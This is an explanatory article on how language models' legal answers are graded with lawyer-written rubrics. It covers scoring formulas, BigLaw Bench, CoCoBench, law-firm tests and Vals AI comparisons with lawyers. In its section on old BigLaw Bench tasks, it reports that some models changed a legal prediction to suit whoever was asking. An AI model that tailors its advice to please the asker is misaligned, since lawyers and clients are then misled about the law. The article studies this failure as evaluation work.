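# Rubric-graded benchmarks for legal answers and drafting by language models

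## How a legal answer is graded with a rubric

In a rubric-graded legal benchmark, a language model does a piece of legal work and a grader checks the result against a rubric, a list of criteria that lawyers wrote. Each criterion is usually a yes-or-no statement about the answer and is usually worth some number of points. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, published an early example in *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024). *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal prose, finds that the leading legal benchmarks have moved to this design since 2025.

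The tasks are open-ended, such as a research memo on whether a client can still sue, a mark-up of the other side's draft contract, or a letter of advice to a board. No answer key could list every acceptable text, partly because wording varies but mostly because two opposite conclusions can both be defensible when courts have split on the rule or the facts support more than one reading. Under German examination law, Nagl explains, candidates have a right not to have a solution marked wrong if it is defensible and they have argued it consistently and with weighty reasons, though a thinly argued solution may still earn few points.

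A lawyer can't do much with a bare "yes, you can sue", even if it is true. She also needs the authority for it, meaning the statute, regulation, judgment or other source that supports it, and the steps that lead from that authority to her client's facts. Models characteristically make two kinds of citation error, and an answer key that contained only the right conclusion would miss both. An invented citation refers to an authority that does not exist, and an unsupported citation refers to a real one that does not support the answer's claim.

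Researchers used to grade legal answers by measuring how many words they shared with a reference text. Nagl reports that experts' scores for legal summaries correlated with ROUGE, a standard measure of this overlap, at only 0.13 to 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. A sound argument in different words scores lower on such a measure than a copy of the reference.

Closed-format tests avoid this problem by asking questions with a fixed answer. LegalBench, an open collection of legal reasoning tasks, mostly compares a model's output with a known correct response. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 88.56%, on the *LegalBench* leaderboard that the testing company Vals AI updated on 1 October 2026. The tenth-placed model was less than two points behind.

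### From the question to the score

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Vals AI built a test of 413 research questions on U.S. law. A practising attorney writes each question around a new set of facts. In one of the public samples, a Virginia haulier leases two refrigerated trailers from a finance company under a lease that makes the payments unconditional. The compressors then fail and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The model must say whether the haulier can stop paying and whether the finance company is liable for the defects.

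The same attorney then writes a reference answer, a list of the authorities that support it, and the rubric. Rubrics have 9.4 criteria on average, and the one for the trailer question has 12. If the law might change, the question includes a date and the model must answer as of that date. At least one other attorney reviews the whole item. Fifteen attorneys with an average of 15 years in practice did this work, and each item took about four hours.

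Writing a good rubric is mostly a matter of wording the criteria well. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) gave their experts a few rules for writing the criteria in *PRBench*, a set of 500 legal and 600 financial tasks from the data company Scale AI. Each criterion should test only one thing, and most readers should agree on whether an answer meets it. No two criteria should penalize the same mistake, and together they should cover everything that a perfect response would contain. Each criterion should also include all the information a grader needs. For example, a grader can check "States that the period is four years" just by reading the answer, but would need to know the law to check "States the correct limitation period."

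In PRBench, a second expert reviewed and edited each task. Independent experts later checked the criteria one at a time and agreed 93.9% of the time that a criterion was accurate, relevant and well made. This agreement is reassuring about the criteria in the rubrics, but it is much weaker evidence that none are missing. Complete coverage is the hardest of PRBench's rules to check. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out that a grader cannot apply a criterion that the rubric leaves out. If the lawyer who wrote the trailer question forgot an exception in the leasing statute, an answer would get the same score whether or not it found the exception.

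Next, a model answers, either in a single response or as an agent, which is a language model that works in many steps with tools such as search and files. The agents in Legal Research Bench can search the web and a database of court opinions, read pages, store what they find, and spend up to three hours on a question.

A grader then marks each criterion as met or not met. Lawyers can do this, but the number of verdicts quickly becomes unmanageable. Drozdov and colleagues tested 13 models on 413 questions with an average of 9.4 criteria each, which requires about 50,000 verdicts. So nearly all large benchmarks use a model grader, a language model that marks answers (called an "LLM judge" in the technical literature). In PRBench, the model grader scores each criterion separately as one or zero. Agreement between model graders and lawyers varies a good deal between studies, as does agreement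 among lawyers.

The last step is to add up the points and convert the total into a grade. The usual advice is not to use the model for this arithmetic. Language models make mistakes when they add up long lists of points, so Nagl recommends that the grader supply verdicts and that ordinary code compute the total and the grade.

### What the grader knows

Unlike general criteria, a rubric for one task contains much of the law that the grader needs. Vals AI used general criteria in its 2025 comparison of legal research products, scoring all 210 questions on the same three. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) lists them with their weights: accuracy (50%), the quality of the cited sources (40%), and fitness to send to a client or colleague (10%). A single list takes little work to write and makes results comparable across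 very different questions, but the reliability of the accuracy score depends on the grader's own idea of the correct answer.

Several academic benchmarks combine general dimensions with task-specific criteria. *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of legal consultation, case analysis and drafting, starts from six general dimensions and translates them into specific criteria for each task. *LexRubric* (2026), also on Chinese law, has 12,337 expert-written criteria for 649 tasks, about 19 per task, grouped under shared dimensions. The grouping lets researchers report which dimensions a model is weak in, as well as how weak it is.

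The other way to give the grader the law is to give it a reference answer. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, the model grader reads the task, an expert's solution and the answer under test, then scores ten general qualities, such as whether the answer spots the issues, applies the rules to the facts and uses the right terminology. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), which uses Brazilian examinations for magistrates, the grader gets the question, the official rubric with its points, and the answer, but isn't told which model wrote it. The grader has no reference answer, so the rubric has to supply the law.

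Both approaches have drawbacks. Nagl concludes that task-specific material improves a model grader's agreement with human graders more than anything else, and that general criteria without it work poorly in law. But a single reference answer ties the grader to one line of reasoning. BenGER's model grader disagreed with the human graders mostly over presentation and over results that the writer had reached by different reasoning from the reference answer. In the second case, the German rule on defensible solutions would protect a candidate.

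A task rubric can have the same fault if it awards points for bare results. Nagl's remedy is to award points for the reasoning, which means stating the rule, applying it to the facts, and weighing the counter-argument. A criterion can then read "applies one of the two competing tests to the delivery date" without specifying which one.

Drozdov and colleagues instead kept only questions with an answer objective enough for attorneys to agree on. They acknowledge that this excludes strategy, negotiation, client counselling and drafting choices with no single correct answer. That is reasonable for a test meant to give firm verdicts, but it means that one of the most careful benchmarks of open legal work omits much of the work for which an answer key is least suitable.

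### The two scores

With the verdicts in hand, there are two common ways to turn them into a number. The weighted score is the points earned, less any deductions, as a share of the points available. In the notation of Akyürek and colleagues, simplified to a single task, criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $I_i$ is 1 if the grader finds the feature that the criterion describes and 0 if not:

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

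Weights in PRBench run from −10 to +10. Before choosing a number, the expert picks one of six levels of importance, from critically important to critically detrimental, which is meant to keep the weights consistent across experts. Faults get negative weights, for instance discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. Harvey used deductions in BigLaw Bench because a person has to find and repair each error, and that effort reduces the value of an otherwise complete draft.

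Only positive weights count in the denominator, so an answer with enough faults scores below zero. PRBench averages the scores over all tasks and then raises a negative average to zero. A negative score on one answer can therefore offset a model's positive scores on others.

The all-pass score has no partial credit at all:

$$\text{all-pass score} = \frac{\text{tasks on which the answer meets every criterion}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

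If a rubric lists faults, an answer must avoid all of them to meet every criterion. Legal Research Bench has only positive weights, from +1 to +3, with at least one +3 for the central legal conclusion. These weights affect its secondary, weighted score but not its all-pass score, which an answer fails by missing any item, whatever its weight. An answer also fails entirely if any web address it cites is invalid or does not lead to the authority claimed.

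Harvey's BigLaw Bench scores sources separately from substance. The source score is the share of points needing support that the model backed with an accurate source. Readers can therefore see when a model does well on substance but badly on sources.

### A worked example

The following example is invented. A homeowner in one state wants to sue a builder from another state over a wall that has failed, and asks whether she is too late. The question turns on the limitation period, the time within which a claimant must go to court, and on tolling, the suspension of that period, for example while a claimant is still a minor. A lawyer writes this rubric:

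| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States the correct limitation period | +3 |
| Identifies the state whose law governs | +2 |
| Cites the controlling authority | +2 |
| Flags that tolling may apply | +1 |
| Notes which facts are missing | +1 |
| Contains an invented citation | −3 |

The rubric has nine positive points. Suppose an answer gives the right period, names the right state and flags tolling, but supports these points with a case that does not exist. It earns 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points and loses 3, so its weighted score is 3/9, or 33%. A benchmark that ignored deductions would give it 6/9, or 67%. Under all-pass scoring, the answer would fail even without the fake case, because it cites no controlling authority and does not mention the missing facts.

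A more cautious answer names the right state, cites the right statute and notes the missing facts, but applies the wrong one of the statute's two periods. It earns 5 of 9 points.

| Scoring rule | Right period, invented case | Wrong period, sound source |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 33% | 56% |
| Weighted score, deductions ignored | 67% | 56% |
| Rescaled from the lowest possible score | 50% | 67% |
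| All-pass | fail | fail |

The third row uses an alternative method that Akyürek and colleagues propose. It scores each answer by where its total falls between the lowest and highest totals its rubric allows, here −3 and +9. They use this method to compare categories of criteria, because all the criteria in one category may describe faults on a given task.

The ranking of the two answers depends on the deduction for the invented case. At −3, the answer that gets the homeowner's deadline wrong beats the one that gets it right. At −1, the two would tie at 5/9, and with no deduction the ranking would reverse. Some lawyers would accept the ranking at −3, since a false citation in a court filing can bring sanctions and casts doubt on everything around it. Others would say that a missed deadline matters far more than anything else on the list because it ends the case. The person who wrote "−3"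 chose between these views, perhaps without noticing.

The deduction also breaks the rule that a criterion should contain everything the grader needs. A grader can't tell from the answer's text alone that a well-formatted case name is false, so somebody has to look it up, or the grader needs a tool that can.

### Choices inside the scoring rule

A less visible problem with the same invented rubric is that it can penalize one mistake several times. An answer might pick the wrong state but then handle that state's law perfectly, giving the right period and statute for that state, flagging tolling and noting the missing facts. It loses the points for the state, the period and the authority, and scores 2/9, or 22%. German examination law forbids this sort of double counting, so an error that follows only from an earlier error must not count again. An examiner following this rule would test the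 later steps against the candidate's own choice of state, and the score would rise to 7/9, or 78%.

That seems right for a student, but the homeowner may still lose her claim if she gets a perfect account of the wrong state's deadline. The rubric's author has to decide whether to grade the answer as a student's work or as advice to the homeowner. Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested on follow-on errors or on alternative solutions.

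Alternative answers that shorten the analysis are even harder to grade. In Nagl's example, the answer to a four-point question decides whether a second question, worth six points, arises. A candidate who defensibly answers "no" to the first question has nothing more to write. If the total stays at ten points, this legally sound answer cannot score above 40%, but if the total is cut to four, a short answer can get full marks. No choice of total is neutral, and Nagl leaves the decision to the examiner.

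Adding up points may not be the right way to grade an answer that contains a serious error. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, an examination committee failed three model-written judgments for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. A model grader gave the same judgments 85 to 90 points, even though it had the committee's criteria and a correct legal analysis. Nagl recommends defining such errors in advance, with a deduction or a lower grade attached. Nobody has tested whether that would have caught the errors in these three judgments.

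All-pass scoring is the strictest way to keep good marks on minor points from hiding a fatal error. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, argue that a report on a company purchase that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either missed risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes. Vals AI adds on its *Legal Research Bench* page that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one because it may seem sound.

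Models look much weaker under all-pass scoring than under weighted scoring. In the study by Drozdov and colleagues, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a weighted score of 85.4% and an all-pass score of 42.9%. By 5 November 2026, the top all-pass score on the live leaderboard was 55.77%, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On whole legal assignments, where a model fails the task if it misses one of dozens of criteria, the top score on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* leaderboard of 19 November was 27.08%.

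The choice of score can change how models rank as well as the scores they get. In Drozdov and colleagues' table, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about four points ahead of GLM-5.1 on the weighted score and about four points behind it on all-pass. Going by the table's standard errors, the all-pass gap is within the usual 95% margin of about six points, so this reversal may be chance, but the two formulas do allow a real one. A model that alternates between perfect and poor answers can score higher on all-pass than a model that reliably gets most of each answer right, yet score lower on the weighted score.

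All-pass scoring is justified only if every criterion is required. Drozdov and colleagues told their attorneys to include only required criteria, and about 41% of the failures in their data involved at least one three-point criterion, so the failures were not all over minor points. PRBench's rubrics, by contrast, deliberately include optional criteria worth one to three points, and requiring answers to meet all of them would fail good work for lacking polish.

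Harvey has taken both positions on partial credit. In 2024 it presented the BigLaw Bench score as the share of a lawyer-quality work product that the model completes for the user, which makes sense if a lawyer is going to finish the draft. In 2026 its researchers wrote that the review of high-stakes legal work gives no partial credit, and its later score measures only whether any work is left to do.

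The trailer question shows how much these uses can differ. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, met all 12 criteria but cited no authority, so it failed the source check. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but missed one criterion. Both answers scored zero. A lawyer who planned to look up the law anyway might prefer Kimi's complete analysis, while one who needed authorities to cite quickly would take Claude's answer.

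## Benchmarks built by law firms and legal AI companies

Companies that sell legal AI publish many of the scores that lawyers see, usually from tests they wrote themselves. A few law firms, which are potential customers for these products, have also built their own tests. In both cases experienced lawyers write the tasks, so the work is fairly realistic, but readers must rely on one organisation to set the questions, mark the answers and choose which results to release.

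### BigLaw Bench

Harvey built BigLaw Bench from time entries, the lines on a bill that record what a lawyer did for a client. Harvey reasoned that a broad set of entries would cover the work lawyers do, because firms bill for it. Former lawyers at large commercial firms ("BigLaw") turned the entries into prompts, attached public documents where a task needed them, and wrote a rubric for each task. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *JudgmentBench* that the benchmark has 100 tasks. They had lawyers judge newly generated answers to 30 of them to compare rubric scores with side-by-side preferences, and they released those 30 tasks.

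Harvey's published percentages for each type of work correspond to 53 transactional and 47 litigation tasks. The largest groups are corporate strategy and advice (15 tasks), drafting for transactions (13), analysis of court filings (12) and case management (11). Only 11 of the 100 tasks are legal research. Harvey left out work that needs several linked steps, and acknowledged at launch that the test favoured tasks that models of the time could do or should be able to do.

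The 30 rubrics that Yang and colleagues list range from two to 26 criteria, with an average of about 13. The shortest is for a question about which form to file for a contested proxy statement, and the longest is for an email telling a client what it may not do between signing a deal and closing it. If each task counts equally and the criteria within a task carry equal points, one criterion in the filing question affects the overall score as much as 13 criteria in the email.

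Yang and colleagues also used a language model to sort 84 criteria from five rubrics by what they reward, then checked the result by hand. About 80% concerned qualities such as precision, depth and completeness, with completeness by far the most common. Most of the others dealt with formatting, style or penalties for errors. A high score on BigLaw Bench therefore mostly means that an answer covers the points the rubric's author expected.

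In one of BigLaw Bench's public tasks, the model must summarise the events in five trial exhibits in chronological order, then identify any conflicts, gaps, contradictions or ambiguities. The task's rubric has 12 criteria. BigLaw Bench rubrics award points for substance, structure and style, and deduct them for invented facts, irrelevant material or an unsuitable tone or length. A made-up criterion in this style would be "Notes that the call log dates the call to 3 May but the email dates it to 5 May", worth two points. The grader would also need the exhibits to deduct points for an invented event.

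The answer score is the weighted score with deductions. Harvey interprets it as the share of a lawyer-quality work product, which is imprecise at best. An answer to the trial task could get every date right and lose only two points for missing the conflict between the call log and the email, even though finding that conflict might have been a trial lawyer's whole reason for requesting the work.

### The source score

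Harvey's separate source score measures how far an answer lets a lawyer check it against the underlying documents, such as a chronology against the exhibits. If a rubric requires the answer to state that a termination fee is $10 million, a matching source point requires it to show where that figure comes from. Harvey's *BigLaw Bench – Sources* (2024) explains that naming the right document is enough. An answer loses points for a missing source but not for an unnecessary one. Harvey's internal standard for its own product is stricter and requires each source to link to the specific passage.

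In August 2024, Harvey based the denominator on the points the rubric required, but in September it based it on the valid points the model made. If a rubric required ten points that need sources and a model made only four, all sourced, the model would score 40% under the August definition and 100% under the September one. Harvey's description of the score as the share of correct statements with an accurate source fits the September definition better.

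Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Legal GenAI Evaluation System*, a trade-press report, gives a source score of 68% for Harvey's system, 24% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 8% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Harvey decided not to tell the general models to provide sources because it found that doing so made their answers shorter and less complete and led them to invent quotations and page numbers. In one of Harvey's examples, ChatGPT got a termination fee wrong after being asked for references.

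That is a decent reason, but the choice also suited Harvey, whose product adds links without being asked. The gap in source scores mainly reflects what each system does by default, so it is less informative for a lawyer who would have asked for a citation for each point.

### BigLaw Bench scores since 2024

| Date | System | Answer score | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% | Harvey |
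| August 2024 | Harvey's own system | 74% | Harvey |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 85.02% | Google |
| February 2026 | GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, as a group | 90% | Harvey |

Harvey's product led GPT-4o by 13 points in 2024. Nine months later, a general model scored 11 points higher than that product had. Google's *Harvey* (2025), which announced this result, discloses in its last line that Harvey belongs to Google's AI Futures Fund, which invests in start-ups. The 100 tasks also seem too few to justify reporting scores to two decimal places. If scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the standard error of the average would be about two points.

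The most recent figure appears to be in Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026), which gives a single rounded number for three model families. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *GPT‑6 Astra* page quoted Niko Grupen, Harvey's head of applied research, saying that the model was clearly better than its predecessor at complex legal tasks. The quotation does not include a BigLaw Bench score.

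Some of the rise from about 60% to 90% could come from the measurement, such as a change of grader. Harvey did not say at the launch who or what applied the rubrics. Models have very likely still improved a great deal, and Harvey describes specific gains. One task asks for two lists under the U.S. rules of evidence: statements that do not count as hearsay, and statements that are hearsay but a court may admit anyway. Early models mixed up the lists or swapped them, and most models now get them right.

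In 2024 Artificial Lawyer predicted that the market would have to change once models scored about 90% on BigLaw Bench. When general models reached that score, Harvey concluded that it needed more tests. It announced extensions for other countries (starting with the UK, Australia and Spain), for individual practice areas and for legal research. It also built a benchmark for agents and an internal system for pairwise comparisons, BigLaw Bench: Arena. Harvey now classes the original BigLaw Bench as a test of short-horizon reasoning, such as reading a contract or answering a question, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a model can do 90% of a lawyer's job.

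The old tasks are still useful as diagnostics. In one, the model predicts how likely certain actions are to trigger a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles its holder to benefits that others receive. Harvey put the question neutrally, then as a fund manager looking for a loophole, then as the holder hoping for the benefit. The experts had agreed on the right prediction beforehand, so Harvey could tell when a model changed its prediction to suit the questioner. It reports that some models did this, but gives no figures. This test doesn't depend on an exact overall score, so the doubts about the benchmark's averages matter less here.

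### BigLaw Bench: Research

Harvey worked with Snorkel AI, which produces expert-written data for AI developers, on the research extension. The tasks concern U.S. case law, and the model must search for the authorities as well as write the answer. In one task, a buyer has acquired a Delaware company's assets and promised further payments that depend on later results. The buyer then reassigns key salespeople and changes the pricing, and the model must assess whether this breaches the purchase agreement. According to Snorkel AI, the tasks cover 15 practice areas.

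Harvey wanted tasks that were hard but not obscure. It began with realistic types of work, such as finding the best case for a proposition or planning a defence, and kept problems that leading models could not solve even with web search. In deciding what counts as failure, it found that an answer generally stops being useful when it meets less than 60% of the required criteria. Above that threshold, even a slightly wrong analysis can save a lawyer time if it cites the principal cases.

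Choosing tasks because models fail them lowers the initial scores, so those scores can't be used to estimate how often a model fails at ordinary legal research. It also distorts later comparisons. Suppose a model has a random one-in-five chance of failing each task in a pool of 1,000. A single run will produce about 200 failures. If those 200 tasks become the benchmark, the same model will score about 80% on the next run and appear to have improved from zero.

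Real failures come partly from chance and partly from lasting weaknesses, so the rebound would be smaller. But a rival of equal ability with different weaknesses would beat the model used for selection, because the tasks were not chosen to expose the rival's weaknesses. Harvey did not name the models it used or say how many attempts each had, and its March 2026 announcement contained no model scores. The design suits Harvey's stated purposes of following progress on hard problems and finding out what its research agents need. For ranking models, it would be much safer to select the tasks using several models and then report scores only from new runs.

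### CoCoBench

Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw and sells an agent called CoCounsel Legal. *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) describes the company's internal benchmark, CoCoBench. Each task has a request in a practitioner's own words, documents such as contracts or pleadings, and a reference answer that attorneys wrote and reviewed. More than 100 legal experts contributed, and they and the engineers spent over 15,000 hours on the benchmark. Alexander, who runs reliability work for CoCounsel, reported hundreds of tasks in May 2026, and by June Thomson Reuters (2026) reported more than 1,000.

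In one task, the agent gets only an antitrust complaint against a client, and must research the claims and possible defences and write the client a memo. A former antitrust partner at Kirkland & Ellis, a large U.S. firm, wrote the task. Software sorts the assertions in the memo by whether they are properly supported, lack a citation, rest on bad reasoning, cite an invented authority or cite the wrong source. Attorneys separately judge correctness, completeness, readability and overall fitness for professional use.

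*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports results for 50 complex tasks that the company estimated would take a lawyer an average of six hours each. CoCounsel Legal finished each task in under eight minutes. Attorneys judged its answer stronger than the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks.

The product's 40% win rate amounts to about 19 or 20 tasks, and the August article has no breakdown of the other 30 or so. They could all have been ties, or all losses, in which case the expert won three tasks for every two the product won. The severity of any losses also matters, since a memo could lose because it was a little clumsy or because it missed a defence that would have ended the case. The attorneys judged whether each answer was fit for professional use, so Thomson Reuters presumably knows how many were not. That number would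 be more useful than the win rate to a lawyer thinking of relying on the product.

Even the 40% figure has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, if the 50 tasks are treated as a random sample. Alexander doesn't say in the article how the company chose the tasks, how many attorneys judged each answer, or whether they knew which answer came from the product. He refers readers to a longer technical article for the method.

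The speed comparison leaves out the time a lawyer would need to check the memo. It also uses a measured time for the product but an estimate for the lawyer. A proper baseline would require lawyers to do the same tasks under stated conditions. The reference answers can't replace one, because Alexander doesn't say how long their authors had.

If the product really beat the reference answers so often, those references are an awkward standard for automatic grading, because a grader that compares each answer with the reference may mark down answers that improve on it. Attorney review can catch these errors, which is a good argument for Thomson Reuters' two-part design.

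Alexander uses the results to argue against scores based only on yes-or-no criteria. He writes that two systems might both mention the right legal standard, but only one might apply it to the facts and deal with competing interpretations. A test that checks only whether the standard is mentioned would give them the same score. This is a fair criticism of a crude rubric, but not of one that awards points for reasoning, as Nagl recommends. Alexander ends by claiming that realistic evaluation changes the leaderboard, but his article has figures for only one product.

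### Tests by law firms

Linklaters, an international law firm based in London, published its test in October 2023 in *UK – The LinksAI English law benchmark*. The test has 50 questions from ten areas of practice, each hard enough to need a specialist lawyer two years after qualifying. Senior lawyers in each area mark every answer out of ten, with five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity. The criteria are general, so markers have to rely on their own knowledge of the law.

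Google's Bard scored highest in the first round, with 4.4 out of 10. GPT-3 got 3.3 and GPT-4 got 3.2. The firm gave GPT-2 zero without marking its answers individually because they were nonsense. Linklaters summarised the models' performance as 1.3 out of 5 for substance, 0.8 out of 3 for citations and 1.4 out of 2 for clarity. Clarity accounted for about 40% of the marks they earned but only 20% of the marks available. The firm recognised that fluent writing made wrong answers seem more authoritative than they were, but its scheme could still give two marks to a clear answer that was entirely wrong.

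In February 2025, Linklaters scored Google's Gemini 2.0 at 6.0 and OpenAI's o1 at 6.4 in *UK – The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*. The gains came from better substance and more accurate citations. The firm still advised against using either model for English law advice without expert supervision, but thought a supervised model could be useful for a first draft or a cross-check. In 2023 it had promised to repeat the test on GPT-5, but its benchmark pages list no round after February 2025. The published scores are therefore for models that are now well out of date.

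The Australian firm Allens (2025) uses a similar scheme. In April 2025, a panel of 23 of its senior lawyers assessed seven models' answers to 30 questions for substance, citations and clarity. o1 and GPT-4o had the highest average scores, but quality varied from answer to answer. GPT-4o did worse overall without web search, though on some questions the search results seemed to weaken its answer.

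In an earlier Allens round, Anthropic's Claude 2 cited an Australian case that did not exist. According to Linklaters' *Australia – Allens AI Australian Law Benchmark*, the invented case closely resembled a real English one involving easyJet, with the airline changed to Australia's Jetstar and the court changed to match. Expert markers help here because a lawyer who knows the English case would spot this at once, while a grader checking only whether the citation looked right might not.

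Neither firm was testing its own product, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But both sell legal advice, so they benefit from the conclusion that clients still need a lawyer. Linklaters published its questions and the models' answers, which lets other lawyers dispute the marks but also means that newer models may have trained on the questions.

### A contract-review comparison

In April 2026, Ivo, a company that sells software for reviewing contracts, published a press release comparing its product with Claude for Word and a practising lawyer from one of the 25 largest U.S. law firms (Ivo, 2026). All three reviewed the same 19 real, anonymised contracts. Claude for Word ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded. Three attorneys, who did not know whose work they were reading, scored each review from 1 to 10 on issue spotting, precision of edits, preservation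 of formatting, judgment and comments.

| Reviewer | Average score | Time per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 4.56 | about 32 minutes |
| Ivo | 4.52 | 2 min 45 s |
| Claude for Word | 3.50 | 4 min 53 s |

The lawyer's time is an average calculated from the total of about ten hours. The release includes no margins of error. As a rough estimate, if the gap between two reviewers' scores varied from contract to contract with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the average gap would be about 0.23 points. On that assumption, there is no clear difference between Ivo and the lawyer, but Claude's one-point deficit is too large to attribute to the choice of contracts.

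The cause of the deficit is less clear. Both AI tools worked with playbooks, which are a company's instructions on the terms it will accept or try to change. Ivo built the playbooks into its own product's configuration but gave them to Claude in a prompt. Ivo defends this as how legal teams use the two tools, and the comparison is reasonable for a buyer choosing between them off the shelf. But it doesn't establish the release's broader claim that purpose-built legal AI beats general AI, because a different setup for Claude might have narrowed the gap.

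The low marks are also odd. If the judges used the scale in the ordinary way, a lawyer from a leading firm did rather poor work, and the near-tie with her is less impressive than it would be if the judges were simply harsh. One lawyer's marks can't show which explanation is right, and she may not be typical of her firm, let alone of the profession.

Ivo calls the study an "independent, third-party benchmark", but in the same release its chief executive says, "We designed this benchmark". The blind judging protects against favouritism in the scores, but the choice of contracts, criteria or settings could still happen to suit the sponsor.

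### Conflicts of interest and secrecy

A company's benchmark can favor its own product without bad faith, because the company is likely to test for the problems it has worked on and knows best, and likely to do well on them. Harvey had put a lot of work into linking answers to documents before it published a score for doing so. The lawyer who wrote Thomson Reuters's antitrust task is an editor at Practical Law, the company's legal guidance service, which CoCounsel Legal relies on. Alexander presents it as a strength that the same in-house expertise guides the agents, the tasks and the criteria. This probably makes the tasks better, but it also gives the product an advantage, because a competitor's memo could be just as sound and still differ from what a Practical Law editor expects.

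Companies also choose which results to publish, so a vendor that runs ten comparisons and releases only the best one can mislead even if every number it reports is accurate. Model makers have reasons to repeat favourable results too, as Google did with Gemini's 85.02%. Anthropic features Harvey as a customer and describes how Harvey uses BigLaw Bench to test every model. Thomson Reuters calls independent benchmarking "crucial" in *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*, which cites a Vals AI study in which CoCounsel did well.

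Some companies have published results that don't favor their own products. Harvey published figures showing that general models had overtaken its own 2024 score, even though it sells a product built on such models. Ivo reported that a lawyer narrowly outperformed its software. These disclosures make it less likely that the numbers are pure marketing, though readers still can't tell what the companies left out.

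Vendors keep most of their tasks private, usually to prevent contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the test. *BigLawBench*, a guide on a website about Harvey's benchmarks, gives this reason for withholding the full set, although about 50 sample tasks are public. Contamination is a particularly serious concern for rubrics because a leaked rubric lists the points that earn marks, which helps a model more than a leaked question does. Writing replacements takes many hours of expensive lawyers' time. Client confidentiality is a much weaker reason for Harvey to withhold tasks, since it built BigLaw Bench from public documents.

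Keeping a benchmark secret does not, however, stop a company from tuning its own product to it. Alexander writes that Thomson Reuters considers no capability ready until it improves on the CoCoBench standard, and that the company tracks progress on a fixed core set of tasks. Harvey uses BigLaw Bench to help model developers improve at legal work. These are sensible ways to build a product, but when developers repeatedly make changes and keep the ones that raise a score, some of the gains will be specific to those tasks. Competitors can't get the same advantage because they can't see the test. To measure real progress, the company would need tasks that its own developers had never seen.

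Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in a rubric, or noticing that it rewards traits typical of one product's answers. Releasing some tasks helps, as with the 30 in Yang and colleagues' study, but a model trained after the release may have learned them. An outside body can also run the private test. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does this with Harvey's private agent tasks, using a panel of three model graders, and reports a top score of 20.8%. Harvey no longer controls the runs or chooses which scores to publish, but it still supplies the tasks and helped design the scoring.

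## Outside comparisons of legal AI products with lawyers

When an outside organisation tests a legal AI product, the vendor doesn't choose the questions or grade the answers. Some outside tests also include a lawyer baseline, which is the scores of lawyers who did the same tasks. A firm can't tell from a product's score of 75% alone whether its own associates would have done better, and the baseline is meant to help it judge.

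Vals AI published two comparisons of legal AI products with lawyers in 2025. Vendors have since updated or replaced the products tested, so the scores are out of date, but any newer comparison will face the same design problems.

### Seven tasks in February 2025

For Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, eight law firms supplied questions, documents, ideal answers and lists of points a correct answer must contain. Vals AI wanted the tasks to reflect the work firms do rather than law-school exercises. Four vendors took part: Thomson Reuters (CoCounsel), vLex (Vincent AI), Harvey (Harvey Assistant) and the start-up Vecflow (its agent, Oliver). Each vendor chose which of the seven tasks to enter.

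Most of the tasks involved finding or restating information in a document. Redlining meant proposing changes to a contract or explaining changes someone else had made. EDGAR research meant finding facts in the U.S. securities regulator's database of company filings.

A model grader received the reference answer and one required point at a time, then passed or failed the response on that point. On most tasks, a respondent's score was the share of checks it passed. Vals AI estimated that one person would need more than 400 hours to mark everything by hand, and argued that human markers also make errors and have biases. It had the failing marks reviewed a second time, which catches undeserved fails but not undeserved passes.

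| Task (questions) | Lawyers | CoCounsel | Vincent AI | Harvey | Oliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction (30) | 71.1% | 73.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 64.0% |
| Document questions (30) | 70.1% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 94.8% | 74.0% |
| Summaries (20) | 50.3% | 77.2% | 58.9% | 72.1% | 62.4% |
| Redlining (20) | 79.7% | – | 53.6% | 59.4% or 65.0% | – |
| Transcript analysis (30) | 53.7% | – | 64.8% | 77.8% | – |
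| Chronologies (10) | 80.2% | 78.0% | – | 80.2% | 66.9% |
| EDGAR research (100) | 70.1% | – | – | – | 55.2% |

The report gives two redlining scores for Harvey, one in its table and one in its text. The lower score is probably right, because it equals 41 of the task's 69 checks, and no whole number of checks gives the higher score of 65.0%.

At least one product scored above the lawyers on four tasks, Harvey tied with them on chronologies, and the lawyers led on redlining and EDGAR research. The margins of error that Vals AI reports are about one standard error, so the usual 95% margin is roughly twice as wide. Even with that wider margin, chance can't explain the best products' leads of 24 to 27 points on document questions, summaries and transcripts, though it could explain Harvey's four-point lead on data extraction.

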